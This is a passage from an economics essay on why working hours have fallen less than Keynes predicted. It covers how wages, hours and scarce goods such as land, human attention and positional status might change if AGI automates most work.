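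She cuts her hours only if *s* is greater than 1, because doubling her spending then more than halves the value of an extra pound. If *s* equals 1, doubling her spending exactly halves that value, and her hours stay the same. For example, if *s* is 1.5 and *k* is 1, then *v* is 0.2. Boppart and Krusell proved that only one family of preferences, which includes this example, is consistent with wages, spending and hours all changing at steady rates.

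To estimate *v*, they took rough long-run averages of 2 per cent a year for productivity growth and 0.4 per cent a year for the fall in hours. Solving 0.996 = 1.02^(−*v*) gives *v* of about 0.2, so every doubling of productivity cuts hours by 13 per cent. The plumber whose rate doubles would take most of her gain as money, going from 40 hours to about 35 and earning about £1,390 a week.

### What fifteen hours would take

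A week of about 48 hours was normal when Keynes wrote. If output per hour rises eightfold, the rule multiplies the week by 8^(−0.2), or 0.66, which gives about 32 hours. For the week to fall to fifteen hours, *v* would have to be about 0.56, almost three times the historical estimate.

This is slightly unfair to Keynes, because his eightfold rise was in living standards. If people cut their hours as they get richer, output per hour has to grow faster than income. With *v* at 0.2, output per hour must rise more than thirteenfold for income to rise eightfold, and the week then falls to between 28 and 29 hours. On either reading, Keynes correctly predicted that hours would fall but overestimated by how much.

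Going from a 35-hour week today to fifteen hours means dividing hours by 2.33. Under the rule, output per hour must then rise by a factor of 2.33^(1/*v*), or 2.33^5, which is about 69. At 2 per cent annual growth, that would take 214 years. It would take 98 years at 4.4 per cent, the fastest regional growth that Andreescu and colleagues report for recent decades, which occurred in East Asia between 1990 and 2025. At 20 per cent, it would take 23 years.

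These figures are very sensitive to *v*. Using two centuries of data, Andreescu and colleagues find that a 1 per cent rise in productivity goes with a fall of about 0.15 per cent in hours. That is a *v* of 0.15, which increases the required rise from 69-fold to 284-fold. In *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and colleagues (2019) estimate that a 10 per cent rise in wages cuts hours by about 1 per cent. With a *v* of 0.1, the required rise is almost 4,800-fold. Boppart and Krusell cite an estimate of 0.18 from a study of individual households, which is close to their own figure.

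Hours might also stop falling. Some economists explain the past decline by supposing that every household needs a fixed minimum of food and shelter. Poor people work long hours to reach it and work less as their income rises above it, but eventually the minimum is too small a part of their budget to affect their hours. Boppart and Krusell acknowledge that under this theory hours will be flat in future, however productive people become. Under their own rule, hours keep falling, provided that pay keeps up with productivity.

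### Why Americans work longer than Germans

The rule does little to explain differences between rich countries. Andreescu and colleagues find that output per hour is practically the same in the United States, Germany, France and Sweden, at about €55 to €60, so under the rule their workers should work similar hours. In 2024 Americans worked 20 per cent more hours than the French and 35 per cent more than Germans. JILPT warns that the OECD figures are better for following one country over time than for comparing countries, but differences this large are unlikely to be measurement artefacts. Both gaps were only 13 or 14 per cent in 1985, which counts against explanations based on a fixed national character.

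The labour economist Richard Freeman, in *Why Do We Work More than Keynes Expected?*, attributes much of the long working week to steep rewards for extra hours. In a law firm where ten associates compete for one partnership, an extra evening of work may earn an associate nothing that week, but it improves the chance of a much bigger salary later. People will work more of these evenings where the winner earns far more than the losers. Hours should therefore be longest in countries with very unequal pay, and the United States has both more unequal pay and longer hours than France or Germany. Freeman also reports that Americans in occupations with wide pay gaps work longer than those in occupations with narrow gaps.

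The timing fits too, since American pay became much more unequal from the late 1970s and hours per head rose over the same years. But ambitious people may choose occupations with large rewards, and might work long hours in any occupation.

Freeman adds that well-paid Americans now work longer than badly paid ones, whereas in the past the poor worked longest. This counts against Boppart and Krusell's rule, which implies that high earners work less. Boppart and Krusell are unsure that the pattern holds over a lifetime, since highly educated people start work later. They also suggest that high pay may be temporary, and that people work hard while it lasts.

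Inequality may also have kept hours up. Boppart and Krusell note that the median American wage has grown very little, and a worker whose pay hasn't risen has no new income to exchange for free time. Under the rule, Friedman's projected rise of about three and a half times in median family income turns a 48-hour week into one of about 37 hours, close to the actual American full-time week of 39. This is only a rough check, because family income also rises when a second person takes a job. If inequality kept hours up, they should have fallen further in Europe, provided growth there reached more people. Inequality can't explain the hours of Americans at the top, who got the pay rises and, according to Freeman, worked more.

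Other explanations start from what people want to buy. Someone who grew up without central heating managed well enough, but after ten winters with it finds a cold bedroom a hardship. In *The Decline of Drudgery and the Paradox of Hard Work*, Epstein and Kimball (2021) list acquired tastes like this, along with new goods and keeping up with the neighbours, among the reasons extra money could stay valuable to people who are already well off. They cite earlier work by Rayo and Becker. Acquired tastes probably help to explain why no country is near fifteen hours. But Germans have central heating and smartphones too, so acquired tastes would produce little or no gap in working hours between Germany and the United States.

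Status competition is harder to escape, because it traps people who would all prefer to stop. Suppose two families want the same house near a good school, and each takes on Saturday work to outbid the other. The price goes up, one family still loses, and both have given up their Saturdays. Either family would lose the house by resting alone, but a rule that kept everyone at home on Saturdays would put neither at a disadvantage. Andreescu and colleagues give this as one reason why workers may need collective decisions to get shorter hours. There is no obvious reason to think that Americans care more about keeping up with their neighbours than Germans do. Status competition therefore predicts a gap in working hours between the two countries only if something else differs, such as inequality or unions' power to restrain the competition.

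Epstein and Kimball favour the explanation that jobs have become more pleasant. Between 1960 and 2019, spending per head more than tripled in the rich countries they studied, while hours per head rose 13 per cent in the United States and fell only 15 per cent, on average, in sixteen others. In their theory, people weigh the free time they lose against the pay they get and how much they like or dislike the work. Air conditioning, flexible hours and managers who no longer shout all make an hour's work less of a sacrifice, which can cancel out people's tendency to work less as they get richer.

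Better jobs could explain the transatlantic gap in working hours only if American jobs had improved faster than German ones. Epstein and Kimball do not argue this, because their subject is the trend within countries. If they are right about the trend, people have taken part of the benefit of growth as more pleasant work, so missing out on some of the free time Keynes expected is no great loss. Keynes thought three hours a day would satisfy people's need to work, but they might want six if they work in a comfortable office with friends.

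### Taxes, laws and bargaining

Taxes reduce what a worker keeps from an extra hour, and the benefits they pay for give people some income whether or not they work. Both discourage long hours. The economists Edward Prescott and Richard Rogerson argued that Europeans came to work less than Americans because European taxes rose more. Boppart and Krusell consider this compatible with their rule, and add that American hours seemed to be falling until President Reagan cut taxes in the 1980s. Bick and colleagues also allow that taxes and benefits may be the main reason hours differ among rich countries.

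Andreescu and colleagues object that European hours were falling long before governments introduced modern taxes. Gethin and Saez found that countries with high taxes do have shorter hours, but they also tend to regulate working time more strictly and to have more people in formal jobs with contracts. Once Gethin and Saez accounted for both differences, the direct effect of taxes disappeared.

Research summarised in *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025), from the American economics institute NBER, suggests that the gap in working hours between countries comes mainly from limits on hours, overtime rules, paid holidays and pensions. Hours are about 20 per cent lower in countries with the strictest workplace rules, such as France, than in countries with none. French workers' hours are 17 per cent below American ones, so strict rules could account for most of that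 gap, but not all of it, because the United States has an overtime law of its own. These are correlations, and people in countries where long holidays are popular are also more likely to vote for them.

Unions can win shorter hours and later lose them. Freeman recalls that in 2006 the German union IG Metall agreed to lengthen the week at Volkswagen from 29 hours to 33 or 34 with no extra pay. In return, the company promised to invest in its German plants. Without the deal, it would have moved production to countries with lower wages.

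### Whether people chose shorter hours or fought for them

Andreescu and colleagues call the link between productivity and working hours "political", because employers want long hours and workers have needed unions, parties and laws to shorten them. In the early Industrial Revolution, when workers had little power, European factory hours rose to 60 a week or more. Hours fell most between 1860 and 1980, when the labour movement was strongest, and have responded less to productivity since then, as unions have declined.

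Boppart and Krusell accept that institutions matter, but think that over a century or more institutions follow what people want. Such a steady decline in working hours across so many countries seems to them to need a deeper cause than the fortunes of particular unions.

Much of the evidence fits both views. Factory workers in the early nineteenth century had little bargaining power, but they were also very poor, and the income effect leads poor people to work more. Self-employed people's hours tend to move with those of employees. Andreescu and colleagues take this as a sign that social norms matter, but it would also happen if everybody wanted more free time as they got richer.

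Bick and colleagues tried to separate the causes using a model of countries at all income levels. They concluded that income effects explain between 71 and 80 per cent of the link between higher income and shorter hours, mainly because productivity differs about sixteenfold between the richest and poorest thirds of countries, while taxes as a share of output differ only about twofold. But their model omits working-time laws, so some of the effect they attribute to income may be due to those laws. The difference in hours they set out to explain may also be too large. In their data, adults work 29 hours a week in the poorest third of countries and 19 in the richest. The NBER summary of Gethin and Saez's data gives a much smaller difference between rich and poor, with 23 hours in low-income countries, 26 in upper-middle-income ones and 20 in high-income ones.

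The most likely explanation is that rising incomes make people willing to trade some pay for free time, while laws and bargaining determine how much they can trade. This would explain why hours have fallen under such different governments, and why equally productive Germans and Americans work such different hours.

Forecasts depend on which of the two has the larger effect. Boppart and Krusell expect hours to keep falling at a modest rate if productivity keeps growing and nothing else changes. Andreescu and colleagues describe a hopeful scenario in which workers everywhere average about 1,000 hours a year, or 19 a week, by 2100, while world output per hour rises from €16 to about €100. Those numbers imply a *v* of about 0.4, more than double their own estimate for the past two centuries. They say this would take political struggles and new laws on a large scale.

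## What people could earn if machines could do all work

A plumber whose hourly rate doubles can take some of the gain as time off. Forecasts of a shorter working week assume that most people will be able to do the same because their pay will rise with output. If machines could do all the plumbing, output might keep rising while the plumber's rate stayed the same, and she would have no gain to take as time off.

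Pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) puts the American labour share at 67.8 per cent in 1987 and 58.4 per cent in 2019, and estimates that more automation would lower the share again but raise the average wage. Workers get more from 45 per cent of £200 (£90) than from 60 per cent of £100 (£60). Pay stops rising only if the share falls as fast as output grows, which some economists think AGI could cause.

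### Why a worker is worth the compute she saves

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what people would earn in an economy with AGI. He assumes that every kind of work could be done with some finite amount of compute (computing capacity), if necessary by controlling a robot, and that the total amount of compute keeps growing without limit. Even so, some jobs might take so much compute that it makes more sense to leave them to people.

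Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. If output keeps growing, bottleneck work must either grow with it or become endlessly more expensive. His examples include feeding people, producing energy and advancing science. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and literature. He suspects that academic economics is also supplementary.

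In this model, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose only people repair power lines and machines do everything else. The number of repairers stays about the same while the number of factories keeps doubling, so repairs become scarcer and more expensive. Once repairs cost more than the compute that could do them, firms start using compute instead.

Restrepo argues that machines will also do any necessary work that people still do, such as repairing power lines. The nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, which might suggest that people could keep some necessary work to themselves. But when one side is enormous, the gains don't require both sides to specialise.

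As long as some necessary work needs people, machines make workers more valuable. A second crane is useless without a second driver, so a building firm that buys one has to bid for another driver. Once cranes can drive themselves, a human driver saves the firm only the cost of the compute her crane would otherwise have used.

Say that replacing her would take three units of compute. While she drives, those three units are free to produce something else, and what they produce is the value of her work. If she asks for more, the firm can let the crane drive itself. If she could also do a job that would take five units to replace, she should switch to it, because she would save more compute there and could earn more. Applied to everyone, this reasoning turns the economy's output into a sum:

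output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the economy's compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replace all human work, and *A* is what one unit of compute produces. (Restrepo adds a separate term for supplementary work that only people do.) A worker whose work would take three units of compute to replace earns 3*A*.

The same ceiling applies to supplementary work. If replacing a pub singer would take eight units of compute and she earns 5*A*, nobody will replace her. But she can never earn more than 8*A*, however rich her audience becomes. Restrepo thinks much of today's work might survive this way, because plenty of people can do it and it pays too little to justify the compute.

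### Ten billion people, measured in compute

Labour's share of output can be no higher than *H* / (*Q* + *H*), where *H* is the computing power of human brains and *Q* is that of computers. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. At 10^17 each, ten billion people would perform 10^27 operations a second. If computers could also perform 10^27, labour's share would be at most one half. If they could perform 10^30, it would be at most about 0.1 per cent.

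To put this in money, suppose that 10^17 operations a second, running all year, add £30,000 to output, and that everybody has a job.

| Compute (operations a second) | Output per person | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | £60,000 | £30,000 | 50% |
| 10^28 | £330,000 | £30,000 | 9% |
| 10^30 | £30 million | £30,000 | 0.1% |

The wage is the same in every row because each person still saves the same amount of compute. If compute doubled every year, the economy would get from the first row to the last in ten years.

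These numbers are uncertain because they are based on the brain, and a machine may need far more or far less compute than a brain to do the same job. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that a sum takes a computer one operation but may take a brain the equivalent of billions. Someone whose work is that easy to replace would earn very little. The labour share is less sensitive to this uncertainty. If people were worth ten times as much compute as in the table, labour's share in the last row would be 1 per cent, and just over three more doublings of compute would bring it back to 0.1 per cent.

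Wages stay constant only in the simplest version of the model, which leaves out scientific progress. When Restrepo adds AI that does research, new knowledge makes compute more productive and, in his formula, raises the value of human work in the same proportion. If compute grew by 10 per cent a year and this knowledge by 5 per cent, output would grow by about 15 per cent and wages by 5 per cent. Workers would get steadily richer, although labour's share of income would still shrink towards zero.

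### Whether total pay would fall

Restrepo argues that AGI cannot reduce workers' total earnings. Suppose one worker in a thousand moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way. The output of these workers would be worth as much as they used to earn. A competitive economy already arranges work so that no such move can raise total output, so these workers must be adding at least that much where they are, and their pay reflects what they add. The argument applies to total earnings and not to each person's, so a translator may lose heavily while workers as a group gain.

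The zone would also have to compete with the machines for land and energy. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if such resources are scarce, but he expects AGI to help expand their supply.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, object that he compares AGI with an economy that has no automation at all, whereas people already work with many machines. A group that wanted to keep working as it does now would have to take some computers into the zone, and those computers might be worth more outside it. They add that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert parts of a job. They also doubt that workers would receive the full value of what they produce if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

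Korinek and Suh model how far wages could fall as machines take over work. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and machines take over the harder ones as technology improves. This makes the economy more productive, but it pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Investment pushes wages up, because adding machines makes people relatively scarcer in the tasks that still need them. Whether wages rise or fall therefore depends on how fast investment grows compared with automation.

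In one of their examples, with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages climb until machines can do about four-fifths of all tasks, then suddenly drop by about 85 per cent. Many years of rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

Korinek and Suh also simulated four paths over time. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages rise at roughly the same rate. If machines can do every task within twenty years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the twenty years end, while output goes on to grow by 18 per cent a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth simulation, AI quickly takes over many tasks but a long tail of tasks still needs people. Wages also collapse, but start to recover around the ninth year, once there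 are enough machines to make workers scarce again.

This result seems to conflict with Restrepo's reassurance mostly because the models make different comparisons. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage under full automation equals what people would earn with no automation at all, so by that comparison nobody has lost anything. But workers at the start of their simulations earn far more, because machines already do about 61 per cent of tasks and people are scarce in the others. Korinek and Suh's starting values imply a final wage about 64 per cent below the initial one.

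Using AI to automate invention could also rescue wages in their model. Wages then rise faster and faster, although they think shortages of fixed resources would eventually slow this growth.

### Work that people want from people

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute could replace athletes, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement. A robot that ran 100 metres in five seconds would be no substitute for an Olympic final. Restrepo answers this kind of objection by arguing that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and asks who would still insist on a human one. His argument is fairly convincing for therapy, where patients mainly want to get better, but much less so for sport, where people pay to see human effort.

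Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that sport doesn't stop the rest of the economy from growing. Wages depend partly on whether spending on human service keeps up with income. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that people whose basic needs are satisfied will spend a growing share of their money in what he calls the relational sector, where the human provider is part of what the customer is buying. He expects workers to move there much as 40 per cent of the American workforce once moved off farms.

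If Imas is right, wages could still rise with output. If people always spent a fifth of their income on other people's work, labour's share of income could never fall below a fifth, even if compute grew a billionfold. Restrepo rules this out by assuming that the mix of things people want doesn't change as they get richer. Thompson and colleagues point to ample evidence that it does change, with richer people spending a larger share of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment.

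But that evidence comes from a time when only people could provide most of these services. Patients who spend more on hospitals may just want to be healthy, and may be happy to let a machine operate. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as those of priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even under full automation, but they think the jobs might not last. Human judges would be hard to defend if AI judges were plainly fairer, and a good enough robot priest might be hard to tell from a human one.

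Most people could also receive little of what is spent on human services, because millions can watch the same footballer while a waiter can serve only a few tables. Workers might together earn a fifth of national income, with a few stars taking much of it.

### How fast it could happen

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to make trials faster too, so they don't regard such delays as permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

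Kapoor and colleagues could be right about the pace of automation and Restrepo about where the economy ends up. But the pace affects wages along the way. In Korinek and Suh's model, slow automation gives investment time to catch up, so a hospital that takes ten years to reorganise may protect its workers' pay as well as their jobs.

Compute could also grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes. Thompson and colleagues report that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018, though progress in the kinds of chip that AI uses has continued for longer. They also argue that some abilities would take enormous amounts of compute, citing ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI at the time scored 16 per cent and the average person 62 per cent. Later models have scored far above 16 per cent, which weakens the example.

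Their point about cost has held up better. A machine may be able to do a job but still be too expensive to use. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of computer vision in which people remain cheaper than machines for some work for decades, even if the cost of automating it halves every year.

### Four scenarios

Wages rise roughly in line with output if some necessary work still needs people and automation is slow enough for investment to keep up. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic's institute, describes a mild version of this scenario. In it, AI makes the American economy 1.6 per cent larger by 2030 than it would otherwise have been, and workers' share of income falls from 60 to 59.4 per cent.

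A government could try to prolong this scenario by slowing automation. Korinek and Suh simulated a government that does so to make wages grow as fast as possible. In their simulation, wages keep rising, but the country eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

In the **uneven displacement** scenario, people are still necessary for some work, but AI takes over other tasks faster than workers can change occupation or firms can build new equipment. This speed distinguishes the scenario from gradual gains. In the extreme case Korinek, Jones and colleagues describe, the American economy is 32 per cent larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI and income from capital is 81 per cent higher, but total labour income is almost unchanged. Office and professional workers earn 11.5 per cent less than they would have without AI, and nearly 18 per cent of them are unemployed.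 Pay in other occupations, such as building and electrical work, is about a third higher.

These numbers depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. In the same extreme case, the average wage is 9 per cent lower than without AI if capital is hard to add, and 30 per cent higher if the economy can add it without limit at the usual return. Korinek, Jones and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios.

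Restrepo expects the disruption to be worst when compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for AI to learn new skills. A firm can then automate a task as soon as AI masters it, and pay for that skill may drop overnight. Meanwhile, workers whose skills AI still lacks can earn a large premium. *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives a possible early example in the builders of American data centres, who earn about 32 per cent more than other construction workers. If compute is scarce, pay changes more gradually.

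**Full automation with wide ownership** adds the assumption that machines can do all necessary work and that there is enough compute for them to do it. Workers whose skills were still scarce lose their wage premium, and everyone's wage settles at the value of the compute their work saves. Most people still live well because they own a share of the machines or receive part of the income from them. In the last row of the table, dividing the income equally would give each person about £30 million a year.

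Under full automation with narrow ownership, the machines, total output and wages can all be the same as under wide ownership, and only the distribution of income from capital differs. If 1 per cent of people owned all the compute in the last row of the table, each of them would receive about £3 billion a year, and everyone else would have £30,000 from a job. Restrepo's account of production doesn't make either pattern of ownership more likely. He suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out its returns.

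### Free time without rising pay

Until now most people have had to give up pay to get free time. If wages stop rising with output, growth no longer helps them do this. Output per person rises about five-hundredfold between the first and last rows of the table. Boppart and Krusell's rule for hours would cut a 35-hour week to about ten hours if wages rose as much, but would leave it at 35 if wages stayed constant.

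Under the rule, a 64 per cent pay cut would lengthen the working week to about 43 hours, if the jobs existed. This estimate is little better than a guess, because the rule describes a period when pay was mostly rising. If research by AI raised wages by 5 per cent a year, people could still work less as their pay rose, as they have in the past, but they would need about 87 years to get from 35 hours a week to 15.

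Income from capital could shorten the working week much faster. Somebody with £30 million a year from a share in the machines would add only 0.1 per cent to her income by working full time for £30,000. She might keep her job because she liked it, but she would have little financial reason to. Like an inheritance, such income makes people richer without raising their hourly pay, so it has an income effect but no substitution effect. If ownership were widespread, the working week might fall below Keynes's fifteen hours without any change in working-time law.

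If only a few people owned the machines, someone with no capital could afford time off only if the owners or the government supported them. Restrepo writes that people in a world with AGI "would not be missed" by the economy, but without that support, this person would still have to work full time.

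## What would stay scarce

If everyone had £30 million a year from a share in the machines, everyone could own a yacht, since machines can build as many as people order. But there is room for only a limited number of houses overlooking the harbour, and people would bid against one another for them until most had dropped out. The money would go to whoever already owned the houses. Economists call this kind of income scarcity rent, because it comes from owning something whose supply nobody can expand.

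### Land, energy and chips

Desirable locations would stay scarce, even though cities can build upwards and fast trains can turn distant villages into suburbs. A tower that gives two hundred households a view of the park blocks the view from the street behind, and there isn't room for everyone to live five minutes from the same beach.

The supply of energy and materials can grow, but more slowly than the supply of software. A new program can reach a million users in a week, while a copper mine or a power line takes years to build. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) lists energy connections, land, human attention and specialised computing capacity as things whose supply is fixed or slow to adjust.

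Computing capacity got cheaper for decades because chips improved faster than people found valuable new uses for them. In a June 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Phil Trammell joked that the steady improvement of chips means the value of computation halves every eighteen months. Patel replied that AI may have ended this. Renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips were now available. Smarter AI models can do more valuable work on the same chip, so people will pay more for an hour of it.

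The high price could fall even if nobody builds another chip. In one of Song's simulations, people want a fixed amount of output from a fixed stock of computers. As technology improves, the rent on the computers falls from 64 units to practically nothing. In another, people want more output than the computers can deliver, and the rent rises from 446 to 607. The H100's price suggests that demand still exceeds capacity.

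### Human time and Baumol's cost disease

Technology cannot raise the limit on human attention. If everyone spent ten hours a week teaching, nursing or coaching somebody one to one, the average person could receive only ten hours of such attention a week. People can get more only by sharing it, as an audience does, or by accepting help from a machine instead.

Human services also tend to become more expensive as everything else gets cheaper. Suppose a worker can make one shirt or give one haircut in an hour, so a haircut costs as much as a shirt. Then a new machine lets her make twenty shirts an hour. A haircut still takes an hour, but a barber who earned only one shirt for it would leave for the shirt factory. A haircut therefore now costs about twenty shirts.

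Services that need a fixed amount of labour become more expensive as wages rise elsewhere, an effect called Baumol's cost disease after the economist William Baumol. His *Unbalanced Growth* (1967) gives the example of a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of labour however productive the rest of the economy becomes. A 2019 Mercatus Center study by Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok calculated the labour cost of a Beethoven quartet that takes four people forty minutes. At the average American production worker's wage, it rose 23-fold after inflation, from $3.02 in 1826 to $70.33 in 2010. Helland and Tabarrok call the performance "costlier but not less affordable", because wages also rose 23-fold and a worker could still buy it with 2.66 hours of work.

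They find the same pattern in American healthcare. Doctors' real incomes have tripled since 1960 and there are more than twice as many doctors per head, so spending on doctors per head has risen about sixfold. Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High* accepts these facts but argues that government spending on health and education greatly increased demand for doctors and teachers, which raised their pay further. For Europe, *Productivity growth in Europe* (2026) reports some evidence that prices in low-productivity sectors behave as Baumol predicted.

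Ticket prices also fit Baumol's effect. American prices rose 87 per cent overall between 2000 and 2025, and 37 per cent for recreation, a category that includes televisions and toys, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Big games, big prices* (2026). Admission prices rose 105 per cent for films, plays and concerts, and 123 per cent for sporting events. Baumol's effect is probably only part of the reason, since a stadium also has a fixed number of seats.

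The cost disease depends on wages rising elsewhere in the economy, and full automation could slow that rise. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models a government that provides a fixed amount of public services. In the model, these services take a smaller share of national spending as automation advances, because nurses' pay follows wages in general, and output grows faster than wages. If machines held wages down as Restrepo expects, anyone with a large income from capital could afford to hire a string quartet. But if everybody had such an income and insisted on human players, there would be too few quartets, and musicians' pay would rise sharply.

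People may also have to spend more time checking what machines do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of carrying out a task is falling towards zero, while the cost of verifying the result remains tied to human time and experience. An AI could draft a thousand bridge designs overnight, but an engineer would still need days to check one before signing for it. Automation could also make such engineers scarcer, because junior staff learn to check work by doing the routine tasks that AI takes over. Catalini and colleagues warn against leaving the checking to other AIs, which may miss the same errors. That is a good reason for caution with bridges, but machines already check sums and formal proofs better than people can, so the need for human checkers will vary widely between fields.

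### Positional goods

More technology can eventually relieve a shortage of copper or chips, but high rank will stay scarce because only a tenth of people can ever be in the top tenth. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in the 1970s that competition for positional goods gets fiercer as material goods become plentiful. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) apply his argument to AI in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*. If anyone can have a good machine-made portrait, people who want to stand out will look for something a machine cannot supply.

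An experiment by Alex Imas and Kristof Madarasz suggests that people want things partly because others lack them. Imas reports that people offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, picked at random, would have no chance to buy it. The buyers were anonymous, so they couldn't have been showing off, and because the exclusion was random, the shortage wasn't a sign of quality. A seller can therefore make a plentiful good scarce by numbering the copies or closing the guest list.

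Status itself may be easier to spread widely. Willemyns, in *At least you're likable*, points out that a society need not have a single ranking. A man who comes last in every race can be the best baker in his street and a bass his choir relies on. The more separate rankings there are, the more people can do well in one they care about. This helps with esteem but not with houses on the harbour, which people can want whichever ranking they do well in.

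### What buyers pay for a human hand

McGurk and Khachaturov expect human work itself to become a positional good. They think buyers will pay for a person's attention, as in therapy; for a person's authorship, as with a handmade bowl; or for someone to take the blame if things go wrong, as a doctor does. They also predict a stronger Veblen effect, in which a higher price makes people want the thing more, but acknowledge that nobody has yet systematically documented this for human-made goods.

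In surveys and rating studies, people say they prefer human work. *Struggle Premium* (2026) found that 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-made work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people rated the same painting or piece of music lower when it was labelled as AI-made.

People who say this do not always pay more when real money is involved. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the same short story, which an AI had written in the style of a published author. Half of the readers believed that the author had written it, and half knew that an AI had. The researchers stopped the story midway and asked readers how much of a fifty-cent bonus they would give up, or how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. Readers who knew about the AI rated the story clearly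 lower, but their average offers differed from the other group's by only a fifth of a cent and a few seconds of typing. Over a third of all readers said they valued human writing more, but even they offered about the same whether they thought the story was by the author or by an AI.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, ran a small market in computer games with 1,025 participants. Some participants designed games by instructing an AI that wrote the code, and an AI also designed games on its own. In the first round, buyers paid an average of 47 cents to play the AI's games and 37 cents to play the human designs. Games by professional designers and other creative workers also sold for less than the AI's. Across all rounds, buyers paid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did. The difference between those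 two premiums was small enough to be chance.

Both experiments used cheap products that people consumed alone at a screen, with no contact with the maker. The result was different when Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for prints they could own. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of human-made work but only 21 per cent to AI-made work. Imas also cites Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. That is one company's account of its own sales, but it fits the idea that people pay for human company more readily than for human authorship.

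Even a high premium for human work might support few livelihoods. McGurk and Khachaturov think the main buyers would be people who have grown rich from AI, and that most others could not afford the human version. Buyers also need some proof that a person did the work, because fakes will be easy to make. If online platforms control the proof, they may keep much of the premium.

### When cheap goods raise rents

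In Song's model, when machines make goods cheaply, people spend more on land and other fixed things, and rents rise, only if total spending on machine-made goods falls. Low prices do not guarantee that total spending will fall.

People in the model want a machine-made good, a fixed good such as land, and a basic resource that they can either use directly or turn into the machine-made good. Let *M* be the total amount of the resource, *X* the quantity of machine-made goods and *q* the price of each one. Then:

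total rent on the fixed good = (*β* / *γ*) × (*M* − *qX*)

Here *β* measures how much people value the fixed good, and *γ* how much they value using the resource directly. The rent is proportional to the resources left over after people pay for their machine-made goods.

Suppose each person starts with 10 units of the resource and an equal plot of land, and that *β* and *γ* are equal. If she spends 6 units on machine-made goods, she has 4 left to use directly. Because she values land as much as direct use of the resource, she also spends 4 on land, so the rent is 4. She can afford this because her own plot earns 4 in rent, which brings her income to 14. If her spending on machine-made goods falls to 1, she has 9 left and the rent rises to 9, although nobody has more land than before.

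Now suppose that the price of machine-made goods drops by 90 per cent. The effect on rent depends on how much more people buy.

| | Price | Quantity per person | Spending | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| People buy a little more | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| People buy ten times as much | 0.1 | 60 | 6 | 4 |
| People buy over thirteen times as much | 0.1 | 80 | 8 | 2 |

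Song would call machine-made goods abundant only if spending on them falls towards zero, as in the second row. In the last row they are just as cheap, but people devote more resources to them than before.

Which row applies depends on how quickly people tire of extra goods, which economists call the curvature of demand. When the price of goods halves, a person's response depends on how much doubling what she has lowers the value of one more unit. If the value falls by more than half, she buys less than twice as much, so her spending falls and rents rise. If it falls by exactly half, her spending and rents stay the same. If it falls by less than half, her spending rises and rents fall. Boppart and Krusell's worker cuts her hours when the first condition holds for money. Song simulated a 100,000-fold rise in productivity with 10 units of resources per person. The rent rose by 7.1 units when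 people tired of goods quickly and fell by 3.7 when they tired slowly.

People tire quickly of any single good, such as tap water, but Trammell doubts they will tire of machine-made goods in general, because inventors keep adding new kinds. He imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago who foresees automation and predicts that people will soon have all the yoghurt, tents and horses they want and spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact people found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. If Trammell is right, rents may rise less than many people fear, but machine-made goods will keep using a large share of society's resources.

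### Who gets the scarce good

A higher rent does not make society as a whole poorer, because one person's rent is another's income, but who owns the land matters a great deal. In Song's model, with equal tastes for land and direct use, each person's share of the land's use is the average of her share of its ownership and her share of all the non-rent purchasing power left after buying machine-made goods.

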